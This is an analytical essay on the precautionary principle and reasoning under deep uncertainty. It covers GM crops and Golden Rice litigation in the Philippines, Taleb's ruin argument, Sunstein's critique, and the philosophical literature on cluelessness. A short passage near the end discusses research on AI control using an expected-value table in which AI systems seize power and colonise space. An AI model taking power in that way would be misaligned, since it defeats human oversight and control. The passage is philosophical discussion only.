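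Gradual cuts are also easier to correct. A government that sees its economy failing can relax them within a year or two, although it will not recover the money it spent on wind farms and power lines. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and Weitzman stresses that the climate takes centuries to respond fully. He describes releasing so much greenhouse gas so quickly as an experiment that may have no precedent in billions of years. Running a modern economy without fossil fuels has no precedent either, but countries can try it at different speeds and copy what works. They cannot test the effects of higher emissions separately, because they all share one atmosphere.

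## Genetically modified crops: unknown harms as a reason to refuse

In the late 1990s a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into genetically modified crops, whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by adding one from another species. Peter Melchett, who then ran Greenpeace in Britain, told the committee that Greenpeace's opposition was permanent and complete. Prospect quotes him as saying it was "based on the view that there will always be major uncertainties". Melchett used unknowability to refuse a technology without forecasting any particular harm, whereas Cowen uses it to dismiss a forecast of catastrophe.

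In a debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Adapting to Climate Change* (2011), Lord Taverne called this position a faith because evidence could not influence it. He quoted Melchett's answer but not the reason for it. That reason makes the refusal an argument, but a weak one, because there will always be major uncertainties about crops bred in other ways as well as about GM crops. Lord Reay, who presented the committee's report to the House of Lords, recalled the example of the common potato, which makes its own toxic alkaloids (Hansard, 1999). The head of the body that assessed novel foods had told the inquiry that the potato could not get permission if someone proposed it as a new food today.

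No feeding study or field trial could answer Melchett's objection, because he could accept every result and still point to whatever the researchers had not thought to measure. His colleague Doug Parr gave edie a better reason for opposing farm-scale trials. With GM organisms, he said, "it's impossible to assess the risk without encountering the risk". A trial in an open field releases pollen and seed, so if the crop is dangerous, the trial may be too. Researchers could answer this objection for a particular crop by showing that it could not spread beyond the field or that they could remove it afterwards.

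Reay noted that by 1999 doctors were widely using GM products and the public welcomed them. Nobody knows everything about a medicine made by modified bacteria in a factory either, so people who accept the medicine but refuse the crop must have a reason besides permanent uncertainty. The obvious candidate is that a crop in a field might escape, while the bacteria are kept in a closed vessel.

The committee opposed banning all GM crops for a fixed number of years. Reay asked how anyone would decide there was enough reason to lift such a ban. He and his colleagues wanted trials of specific crops, with each result determining whether to go further.

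### Local harm and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues based a theory on the danger of modified organisms escaping. Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events, and Read is a philosopher. Under their rule, people should not take an action suspected of causing severe harm to the public worldwide unless scientists are nearly certain it is safe. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the action.

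They apply this rule only to *ruin*, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who loses his whole fortune cannot go on playing, and a species that dies out does not come back. Local harm, by contrast, stays roughly where it started and leaves other people free to learn from it. One person's death crossing the road, for example, does not cause everyone else to die the same way. For local harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

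Unlike Melchett, Taleb and colleagues have a way of telling activities apart when nobody knows what might go wrong. They ask whether a harm of any kind could spread through the whole system, which they think science can establish reliably without naming the harm. The test resembles the European Environment Agency's use of persistence as a stand-in for unidentified dangers. Small amounts of nuclear power pass because people have studied the risks extensively and the damage from an accident, though it can be terrible, is limited. Vaccines also pass. GM crops fail because they can cross with wild plants and because nearly everyone eats them. In 2014, almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified.

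Taleb and colleagues also treat doubts about scientific models as a reason for more caution, not less. Suppose people expect a crop to bring a gain of 5, and any result below −10 would be ruin. If the possible results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of ruin is about 0.13%. If scepticism about the model leads them to double the standard deviation, the chance rises to about 6.7%. But the same scepticism applies to any model of what happens without the crop, so the comparison depends on which choice could lead to ruin at all.

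### Surviving repeated exposure

The ruin argument is strongest against people who dismiss each small risk separately. If each action has a chance *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance of ruin each time (*p*) | Chance of surviving 1,000 exposures | Chance of surviving 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% |
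| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

When *p* is small, the overall chance of ruin depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*, so 1,000 exposures at 1 in 1,000 are about as dangerous as 10,000 exposures at 1 in 10,000, the figure Taleb and colleagues use as an example. They conclude that a policy of accepting small risks of ruin eventually leads to ruin, and that people should treat ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

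That conclusion can fail if *p* shrinks with each exposure, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the first exposure carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, and people learn enough from each one to halve the risk of the next. The risks are then 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, which total no more than 0.2%. The chance of surviving even an endless series of exposures is therefore at least 99.8%.

People may also be unsure whether there is any danger. Someone who thinks it equally likely that *p* is 0 or 0.001 should expect to survive 10,000 exposures with a probability of just over 50%, rather than 0.005%. If she then sees 1,000 exposures go by without ruin, she should lower her probability that *p* is 0.001 from 50% to about 27%. (As with the record of past inventions, this is less persuasive if ruin would have left nobody to look.)

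Independence is a strong assumption for crops. If 1,000 farmers plant the same variety, they do not necessarily run 1,000 separate risks. The doubt may be about whether that variety has a ruinous flaw, and a 0.1% chance that it does remains 0.1% however many fields they plant. It is also unclear whether one exposure is a new gene, a new variety, a harvest or a field, so *n* could be anywhere from a few dozen to many millions.

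The formula also leaves out any danger in refusing. A gambler can leave the casino and keep his money, but people who give up a technology still face whatever dangers it might have helped with. If planting the crops carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year and refusing them carried 2 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 90% with the crops and 82% without. Over a long enough period both chances would approach zero, so the formula would not favour refusal. This is the same as Manson's problem of the rival catastrophe, and Taleb and colleagues make the problem worse by describing the harm from ruin as infinite.

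They see no such danger in refusing GM crops. They compare people who cite famine as a reason to grow the crops to someone urging the poor to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy. They are right that a famine, however terrible, is usually not ruin in their sense. But the comparison with roulette assumes that GM crops could cause ruin, which is the question in dispute.

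### Where the value of p comes from

When critics ask whether they are biologists, Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody asks an expert on roulette probabilities whether he is a carpenter, and that knowing a great deal about biology is no substitute for reasoning correctly about long series of small bets. That is true of the formula but not of the value of *p*. A probabilist can work out what follows if a roulette wheel is fair, but somebody has to examine the wheel to find out whether it is.

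Opponents who cite unknown harms point out that GM crops spread and that engineers make them. They argue that conventional breeders change plants slowly and locally, so a harmful variety dies out before it gets far, whereas a gene moved from a fish into a tomato has not been through that process. But conventional breeding has not always been slow or local. In the 1960s and 1970s, new short-stemmed varieties of wheat and rice spread across much of Asia within about two decades. Breeders have also exposed seeds to radiation to produce random mutations, and farmers grow many of the resulting varieties. If speed and scale make a crop dangerous, the same argument should have ruled out these crops too.

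Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on one crop with the Irish potato famine, in which disease destroyed potatoes that were not genetically engineered. They accept that planting a single crop over huge areas is a concern in itself, and argue that engineering makes it much worse. They may be right, but to the extent that uniform planting causes the danger, the obvious precaution is to grow more varieties, engineered or not.

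The evidence on escape is mixed. *Of maize and men* (Flothmann and van Aken, 2001), which presents Greenpeace's side, quotes a claim by the biologists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver that hybrids between crops and wild plants would quickly disappear once farmers removed the crop, supposedly because the added genes give no advantage outside farmland. That is plausible for many genes but too confident as a general rule, since oilseed rape that tolerates weedkiller now grows wild along roads in North America. But surviving on a roadside is far less serious than ending agriculture, and although a harm must be able to spread to ruin everyone, most things that spread do no such damage.

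### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2002) objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot guide decisions, because every option carries risks. Under this version, a speculative risk to health, safety or the environment is enough to require regulation, even if the regulation is expensive. Sunstein finds it in the Wingspread statement and in the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, which held that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential harms. He calls weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration, "unobjectionable and important".

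Suppose a government follows the strong version and bans GM food. Some people believe GM food could cause serious ecological damage. Others believe it could make food cheaper and healthier in poor countries, in which case a ban would lead to deaths. Neither belief is certain, but the strong version doesn't require certainty, so it forbids the government both to allow GM food and to ban it. Deutsch made a related point when he said that blind pessimists are blindly optimistic about existing practices.

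Sunstein thinks this is the normal situation, even when the only danger in a rule is its cost. One of his examples is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and might save anywhere from 6 to more than 100 lives a year. Some economists think that expensive rules kill people by making them poorer, with estimates ranging from one death per $7 million spent to one per $50 million. At those rates the arsenic rule would cause between 4 and nearly 30 deaths a year, so it might kill more people than it saves. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures. He says only that reasonable people believe there is such an effect, which is enough for the strong version to apply.

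He suspects that people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to assume nature is benign. A child harmed by a new food would be a visible victim, but arguments about precaution would probably leave out a child who stayed ill because a better food never arrived.

In *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Per Sandin and colleagues answered the charge that the principle would forbid all action. They argued that this is true only of an absolutist version, which rules out everything that might conceivably do harm. A sensible version applies only when there is some scientific evidence of a threat, and people can apply it to precautions as well as to the activities they are meant to control. If the evidence of danger is much better for one than for the other, the principle gives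 a clear answer.

Sunstein had tried to allow for this by including a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility in his strong version. His objection still works if the threshold is low, since the feared harms and the hoped-for benefits of GM food would both meet it, but it fails if the threshold is high enough to exclude one of them. Sandin's reply therefore rescues the principle from paralysis, but the rescued version does not support Melchett's permanent refusal, because the fact that there will always be uncertainties is not scientific evidence of a threat.

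Taleb and colleagues avoid paralysis in another way, by considering only ruin. They object that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. They say they trust nature because of its long record of avoiding ruin, not because they think it is kind. Under their rule, if exactly one of two choices could lead to ruin, people should avoid that choice. They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new remedy, because interventions have side effects. This preference works well when the danger comes from something recent that people can stop doing, but it is less helpful when the danger is already there, as with a vitamin deficiency.

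One of Sandin's co-authors, Martin Peterson, later turned against the principle in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that nobody can consistently combine a preference for whichever act is less likely to be fatal with conditions he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet. One condition is that some change in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly offset a given change in the chances of ordinary ones. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that a supporter of precaution can reject this condition, because fatal and ordinary outcomes may not be comparable in that way. He also thought Peterson had misstated the principle and treated uncertainty too narrowly. Their dispute is about how to rank acts whose outcomes are already identified, so it does not depend on unknown effects.

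### The expected benefit of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a better test of these arguments than GM crops in general, because it is meant to prevent a disease. Its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, but not in the grain. Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

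Those figures describe the whole problem, and Golden Rice would solve only part of it. In *Potential Health Benefits of Golden Rice* (2004), Roukayatou Zimmermann and Matin Qaim valued the rice's health benefits in the Philippines at between $16 million and $88 million a year, depending on their assumptions. They expected the rice to supplement other ways of providing vitamin A rather than replace them.

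Opponents think even the lower figure is too hopeful. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals' *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (2024), several groups in 2019 cited an Indian study reporting that the rice contains little beta-carotene and soon loses it, so farmers would have to vacuum-pack the grain. Taleb and colleagues point out that governments can add vitamins to food in conventional ways. If those work well, the rice adds less benefit. But this disagreement is about a known, measurable effect, and researchers could largely settle it by storing the rice, feeding it to consenting volunteers, and testing their blood.

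### What safety reviews can show

*Genetically Engineered Crops: Experiences and Prospects*, a 2016 review by the United States National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones. Its committee compared long-term health records from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those from Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. It found no differences in disease that it could attribute to GM food. It did find that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to some of the weedkillers and toxins used with GM crops, which was a serious farming problem. The committee also acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect.

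Some defenders of GM crops go further. *Tempest in a Tea Pot* (2014), written from inside the seed company Monsanto, lists the bodies that have affirmed the safety of GM crops as if that settled the matter. A 2021 commentary, *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security*, claims that there has been no evidence of harm to human health or the environment in 25 years. The National Academies' finding is more cautious and more useful because it specifies which crops the committee examined and what it compared them with.

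A clean record can rule out large risks but not very small ones. If each of 1,000 independent exposures had a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so a thousand clean exposures are strong evidence against a risk that high. But the chance of seeing none would be 37% if the risk were 0.1%, and almost 100% if it were one in a million. Taleb and colleagues are right that no realistic number of harmless harvests could show that the chance of ruin is below one in a billion.

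Taleb and colleagues overlook that people usually come to believe a chance of ruin is tiny by understanding how the thing works. People already eat beta-carotene in carrots and leafy vegetables. It is hard to describe how putting it into rice grains could end human life or destroy the world's ecosystems, even if the gene spread to every wild rice plant in Asia. Adding the gene might have changed the plant in some other way, and Taleb and colleagues are right to ask whether regulators look hard enough for such changes. Such a change could make one variety of rice unhealthy, but it would cause ruin only if it spread beyond rice or harmed nearly everyone before doctors noticed.

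The case for refusal can also be made without infinities, by comparing finite losses. Suppose, for illustration, that Golden Rice would save 1,000 children a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all. With about 8 billion people alive, the rice would take more lives on average than it saved if it had more than a 1 in 800,000 chance of killing everyone. If future generations count as well, a much smaller chance would be enough. A very small risk of ruin could therefore justify refusing the rice, but only if there is some reason to think that the rice adds to that risk. Not knowing the rice's future effects isn't such a reason, because for all anyone knows, skills gained from developing such crops might one day save the world's food supply from a new disease, and one could just as easily give that a 1 in 800,000 chance.

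Bt eggplant contains a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to an insect pest. A wild relative that acquired the gene might gain an advantage from it, which could help the gene spread and persist. That does not make ruin likely, but it gives regulators a reason to study Bt eggplant's wild relatives more closely than those of Golden Rice.

### The Philippine rulings

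Philippine judges have been deciding how much proof to demand since 2012, when the farmers' network Masipag, Greenpeace and others went to court to stop field trials of Bt eggplant. In 2013 the Court of Appeals ordered the trials to end. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2015, reasoning that the risk of severe and permanent harm remained uncertain and that genetic contamination would be disastrous in a country with rich biodiversity. It also halted all new applications for GM organisms until the government wrote better rules. Seven months later it set this decision aside because the trials had finished before any court had ruled. It added that a verdict on the merits would hold back further research, and that any future threat from the completed trials was "more imagined than real".

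In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat. Masipag, Greenpeace and others sued again in 2022, and on 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals ruled for them, revoking the permits for Golden Rice and Bt eggplant. The court blocked commercial growing until government agencies submitted "proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements", according to TRT World, which quoted the ruling.

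The court wrote that potentially severe threats to people and the environment arise "because of the conflicting scientific views and uncertainties". The Rio Declaration starts from an identified threat, but here the court derived the threat from the uncertainty. That is close to Melchett's reasoning, and a court could apply it to any new crop about which scientists disagree.

The ruling had other grounds. According to Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*, the petitioners had complained for years about poor consultation and a lack of independent risk assessments. A court can reasonably require agencies to follow their own rules, whatever it thinks about unknown harms. Agencies can meet that requirement, but nobody can prove that a crop has no unidentified effects.

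The court's order made proof harder to obtain because it stopped field testing as well as commercial growing until the agencies had dealt with all the safety, health and legal issues (Pulta 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). Field tests are one of the main ways to find out how a crop behaves outdoors. Parr would reply that they are also how a dangerous crop gets out. That objection has some force for Bt eggplant but very little for Golden Rice, which Philippine farmers had already begun to grow.

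In August 2024 the Court of Appeals narrowed part of its ruling but kept the ban on commercial growing of both crops, Inquirer reported. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) then asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* (November 2024). The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet. Supporters of GM crops have also been making their case to judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event for members of the judiciary, run by ISAAA, which promotes such crops, and the industry group CropLife. Participants in a similar workshop in 2025, held with the seed company Bayer, had called for a "risk-based" use of the precautionary principle.

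Despite the dispute over Golden Rice, Philippine regulators approved another GM rice in April 2026, with added iron and zinc meant to reduce anaemia and stunted growth in children. Its developers hope it will supply up to 30–50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that Masipag wants the government to suspend planting. The network blames poor nutrition on poverty, rising prices and falling wages. PhilRice has itself publicised figures that partly support this diagnosis. They show that half of preschool children in the poorest fifth of the population are stunted, compared with one in eight in the richest fifth.

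Poverty may well be the main cause of malnutrition, but more nutritious rice could still help while people remain poor. Masipag also asks the government to publish all the biosafety documents and strengthen its monitoring before releasing any new GM organism. A government could meet these conditions, whereas Melchett's opposition was permanent.

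## James Lenman's bandit: whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

A court that blocks a new crop changes what some farmers grow, whom some of them meet, and eventually who is born. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that effects of this kind far outweigh the effects people can foresee. He imagined a bandit called Richard, who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard's gang slaughters the villagers, but he spares a pregnant woman out of pity, and many generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler.

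*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) retells a more recent story that may be true. Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, told his successor that as a boy he had saved the young Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

Neither story shows that the rescue did more harm than good. If a woman who lived two thousand years ago has any descendants today, she is probably an ancestor of nearly everyone in Europe. Richard's mercy therefore also led to the births of Hitler's victims and of the soldiers who defeated him. Lenman argued that nobody could ever add up all these good and bad effects.

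### Lenman's argument

Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Killing someone, sparing someone or having a child changes who is born later.
2. The differences multiply with each generation, so they soon far exceed the effects anyone could foresee.
3. Nobody can tell whether these later effects are good or bad overall.
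4. So nobody can tell which of two such acts has the better consequences.
5. So consequentialism tells people almost nothing about what to do.

A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare argues that if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because doing so also changed who was born later. Since he obviously did act wrongly, the handout concludes, consequentialism must be false.

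People who act on a forecast of catastrophe usually want to bring about better consequences, so the argument applies to them too. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why remote effects do not fade away. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, the two of you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay is very likely to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then a consequence of your decision to stop.

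Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects cancel only partly, leaving a remainder that grows with the number of effects. If an act has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the average size of their total grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. The table gives the chance that an act with a known benefit turns out better than the alternative once these effects are included.

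| Foreseeable benefit | With 10,000 unforeseeable effects | With 1,000,000 unforeseeable effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 50.04% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 62% |

So Lenman is right about small acts of kindness. The chance that helping the old lady will turn out for the best is very nearly 50%.

### Helping someone across the road

Greaves replies that people can choose the act with the higher expected value without knowing which act will turn out best. In a comparison of expected values, the unforeseeable effects of helping the old lady cancel out exactly.

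Suppose there is one chance in a trillion that helping an old lady leads, by a chain of accidents, to an extra dictator who kills 10 million people. That is an expected loss of 0.00001 lives. But for every story in which helping her produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Both acts therefore have the same expected loss from such accidents, which leaves only her need for help to consider.

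This reasoning uses the principle of indifference, which Lenman rejects. The principle gives contradictory answers when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities, as Alexander's starship showed. Greaves agrees that it fails as a general rule but thinks some restricted version must be true. If you know only that someone is about to toss a possibly biased coin, you should still give heads a probability of one half. Doctors who interpret a medical trial commonly begin by treating some set of possibilities as equally likely. In the case of the old lady, each story has an exact counterpart, so there is an obvious way to pair them off. That seems right, although Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly where the principle applies.

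Lenman had another objection, which would stand even if the unknown effects cancelled out. He compared the foreseeable benefit of an ordinary act to sparing a dog a broken leg on D-Day. If the planners had no idea which of two landing plans would save more soldiers, but knew that one would break a dog's leg, the injury would be only a very feeble reason to choose the other plan.

The reply in the MIT handout is that the size of the unknown stakes is no reason to scale down the known ones. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly argues that large invisible stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. This seems correct. The planners would be anxious because so much depended on their choice, but their anxiety would not favour either plan, so if they knew nothing else, they should spare the dog.

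Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, gives a different reply, based on statistics. She argues that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people have good reason to follow them even though they cannot trace the effects of any one act. This helps when an act belongs to a well-studied pattern, as vaccination does, but it helps less with a precaution nobody has tried before.

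### Donating for malaria nets

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem in what she calls complex cases. In these cases, people have some reason to think that one act will tend to have much better remote effects than another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated nets.

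The foreseeable benefit is unusually well measured. Mogensen puts the cost of a net at about $4.50, and quotes a 2018 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,480. But a child who survives adds to the population and may later have children. Parents also tend to have fewer children when fewer die. Many studies find that this offsets the lives saved, while others find that it does so only partly, so it isn't clear whether the nets make the population larger or smaller.

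It is also unclear which would be better. A larger population puts more strain on wildlife and natural resources, but more people also tend to produce more inventions. If the additional people's lives are worth living, their existence may be good in itself. There may be political effects too. The political scientist Emily Clough worries that when outsiders pay for health services, governments provide fewer of their own and citizens stop demanding them.

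These opposing arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, so they may not be equally strong. For example, the evidence that crowding destroys habitats is quite different from the evidence that crowding encourages invention. Someone who can't decide between the two sides has no basis for giving each a probability of 50%.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Purely simple cases are certainly hard to find. Helping an old lady across the road might encourage onlookers to be kind or teach her to rely on strangers, and those two effects are not symmetrical. But they are small and local, while the chains of accidents that lead to dictators are equally likely whether or not one helps her. The distinction may apply better to effects than to acts, since the same act can have remote effects of both kinds.

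Greaves finds complex cases everywhere, including decisions about going to war, raising taxes to pay for schools, choosing a degree and giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. She concludes that either would-be donors feel more discomfort than they should, or she has not yet found its real source.

### Probabilities given as ranges

One honest way to treat a complex case is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose that $9,000 spent on nets saves two children, and that the effects on population are equivalent to ten more lives gained or lost. If the chance of the bad result is *p*, the expected gain from the donation is 2 + 10(1 − 2*p*) lives, which is positive as long as *p* is below 60%.

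If the evidence allows any value of *p* from 30% to 70%, the expected gain could be anywhere from 6 lives saved to 2 lives lost. Philosophers have proposed several conflicting rules for choosing in this situation.

| Rule | What it implies about giving the $9,000 |
|---|---|
| Maximality: an act is allowed unless some other act is better under every probability in the range | Both giving and keeping the money are allowed |
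| Restrictive rule: an act is allowed only if no other act is better under any probability in the range | Neither is allowed |
| Supervaluational rule: an act is definitely allowed or forbidden only where all the probabilities agree | There is no definite answer |
| Gamma-maxmin: choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest | Keep the money |

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Mogensen considers gamma-maxmin far too pessimistic, because it makes people act as if the worst estimate were true. He claims only that nobody can rule out maximality, not that it is correct.

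Mogensen then asks whether someone who wants to do as much good as possible must prefer donating to malaria nets over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. He thinks the difference between the two donations depends almost entirely on their very long-run effects, even though nearly everyone would say that saving a life is better than granting a wish. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, raising the risk by one in ten thousand trillion would cancel out saving one child.

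Saving children from malaria might raise or lower that risk by affecting the environment or the pace of invention, and nobody knows which. If the donation slightly raises the risk under even one admissible set of probabilities, maximality allows the donor to choose Make-A-Wish instead. Mogensen expects the same to be true of other charities that help the world's poorest people.

The argument may also weaken the case for precautions against extinction. Mogensen notes that nobody has good evidence that spreading awareness of the dangers of artificial intelligence or synthetic biology achieves its aim, or is likely to get any soon. He therefore doubts that people are obliged to support such efforts. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities are best, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating people's uncertainty.

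Maximality can permit people to forgo a guaranteed gain when they consider precautions separately. Suppose a government knows that there will be an epidemic of either influenza or a coronavirus. Stockpiling drugs for either disease costs 10 and prevents a loss of 25 if that disease arrives. The chance of influenza is somewhere between 10% and 80%. The expected net gain from buying the influenza drugs then ranges from −7.5 to +10, and that from buying the coronavirus drugs ranges from −5 to +12.5. Under maximality, the government may refuse each stockpile in turn, although buying both would guarantee a gain of 5. It could avoid this mistake by considering both purchases together. Mogensen describes a pair of bets with the same structure, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga.

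*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* raises another problem: no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. In the malaria example, maximality requires the donation if the highest plausible value of *p* is 59% but makes it optional if that value is 61%, and nobody can judge the evidence that finely. One remedy is to give extreme probabilities less weight without excluding them, but that brings the method closer to using a single best guess.

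Some people would make a best guess of each option's total value and choose the option with the highest, a response Lewis (2023) discusses in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. He has argued elsewhere that people make better decisions this way than by working with ranges. He points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard questions about world politics, and that judging the effects of an action requires similar skills. The comparison is reasonable for effects over a few years, but nobody has been able to check forecasts of an action's effects over a million years.

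### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The malaria example leaves out consequences that nobody has imagined. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) ask how a rational person can prepare for these. People cannot choose which possibilities they are unaware of, and a new one always comes as a surprise. But they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. The European Environment Agency relies on this kind of learning when it treats novelty and persistence as warning signs.

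People also need a way to revise their beliefs when a new possibility occurs to them. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed keeping the old probabilities in the same proportion. Suppose you gave a project a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, and now notice a third outcome to which you give 10%. Success falls to 54% and failure to 36%, still a ratio of three to two. Steele and Stefánsson have argued that rationality does not always require this, because a new possibility can change how people see the old ones. An engineer who discovers an unfamiliar way for a bridge to collapse may doubt her estimates for the familiar ways too.

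Anthony DiGiovanni draws a much more radical conclusion in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). He argues that people who give equal weight to everyone their actions might affect, anywhere and at any time, have no reason to prefer any act to any other.

His method starts with a list of the outcomes people have thought of, plus a "catch-all" for everything else. Even the listed outcomes are vague, so he divides each into more detailed versions and assigns values to them. He then calculates the expected value of each act under every plausible combination of values and probabilities. As with maximality, one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of these combinations.

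He applies this to AI control, research on stopping AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The table gives two of his calculations. In both, the research reduces the chance that AI systems will seize power and colonise space.

| Outcome | Change in its probability (percentage points) | Value, hopeful version | Value, gloomy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems take power and colonise space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
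| Benevolent people colonise space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people colonise space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research succeeds in both versions, but in the gloomy one a future run by benevolent people is worth less than a future run by AI. DiGiovanni also considers versions in which the research backfires, for instance by making AI companies complacent. Since the research makes things better in some plausible versions and worse in others, he concludes that impartial altruists have no reason to support or oppose it.

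DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", but says that replacing a range with a single guess would be even more arbitrary. However, the result depends heavily on the value of the catch-all. With "anything else" at 0, the benevolent future has to be worth more than 1.42, about twice the value of the AI future, for the research to do good. If "anything else" were worth 0.7, that threshold would fall to 0.79. DiGiovanni would say that this supports him, because nobody knows what the catch-all is worth. It also means that the outcome largely depends on how wide someone chooses to make the ranges. DiGiovanni quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who wrote in 2021 that no plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for reducing risks from AI.

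DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, a 2026 summary of the argument, addresses the objection that unknown effects cancel out. He argues that not knowing the direction of these effects is different from knowing that they balance exactly. He adds that discovering a new possibility should change what people expect of those still undiscovered, which would upset the balance. A commenter, Robi Rahman, answered that people who know which way their estimates are biased should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that the overall correction is unclear.

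His point about new discoveries is weaker than it looks. Someone who gives a tossed coin an even chance of landing heads will change her mind if she glimpses it, but the even chance was still reasonable before she looked. Likewise, people can expect unknown effects to balance and revise that expectation when they learn more. His other point is stronger. An exact balance needs a positive reason, like the mirror-image stories about the old lady, and there is no such reason for an act as unusual as founding a new field of research.

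Several replies came from an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum. *The Train to Arbitraryland* argues that it is unclear where people's understanding becomes too vague for them to trust their best guess, and that a guess about the good of everyone would be justified in at least some contrived cases. DiGiovanni puts the limit where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions usually fall within that limit, because people understand the causes at work and have a record of success. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that cluelessness is a serious problem, but advises people to begin with the reasons for and against particular acts instead of estimating the welfare of the whole universe.

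DiGiovanni limits his conclusion by saying that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A health minister whose job is to protect the public over the next thirty years does not need to know whether people or machines would make better use of distant galaxies.

### Cowen's large stakes

Tyler Cowen replied to Lenman in 2006, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*. He accepted that long-run estimates have a very wide margin of error, but argued that some short-run benefits are large enough to be worth pursuing anyway. In his later book *Stubborn Attachments*, he added that when two options are roughly equal, a small improvement to one may not settle which is better. The dog's broken leg may therefore be too small to decide the choice under such uncertainty, but a very large benefit will still decide it.

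Greaves reads Cowen as relying on the idea that the unforeseeable effects of large acts cancel out, an idea she rejects. His argument works better if it relies on how quickly those effects grow with the size of the act. Suppose that saving one child has unforeseeable effects that typically amount to 100 lives saved or lost. If these effects are independent for each child, they grow with the square root of the number of children saved, so for a million children they typically amount to about 100,000 lives. The foreseeable benefit is a million lives, ten times as large.

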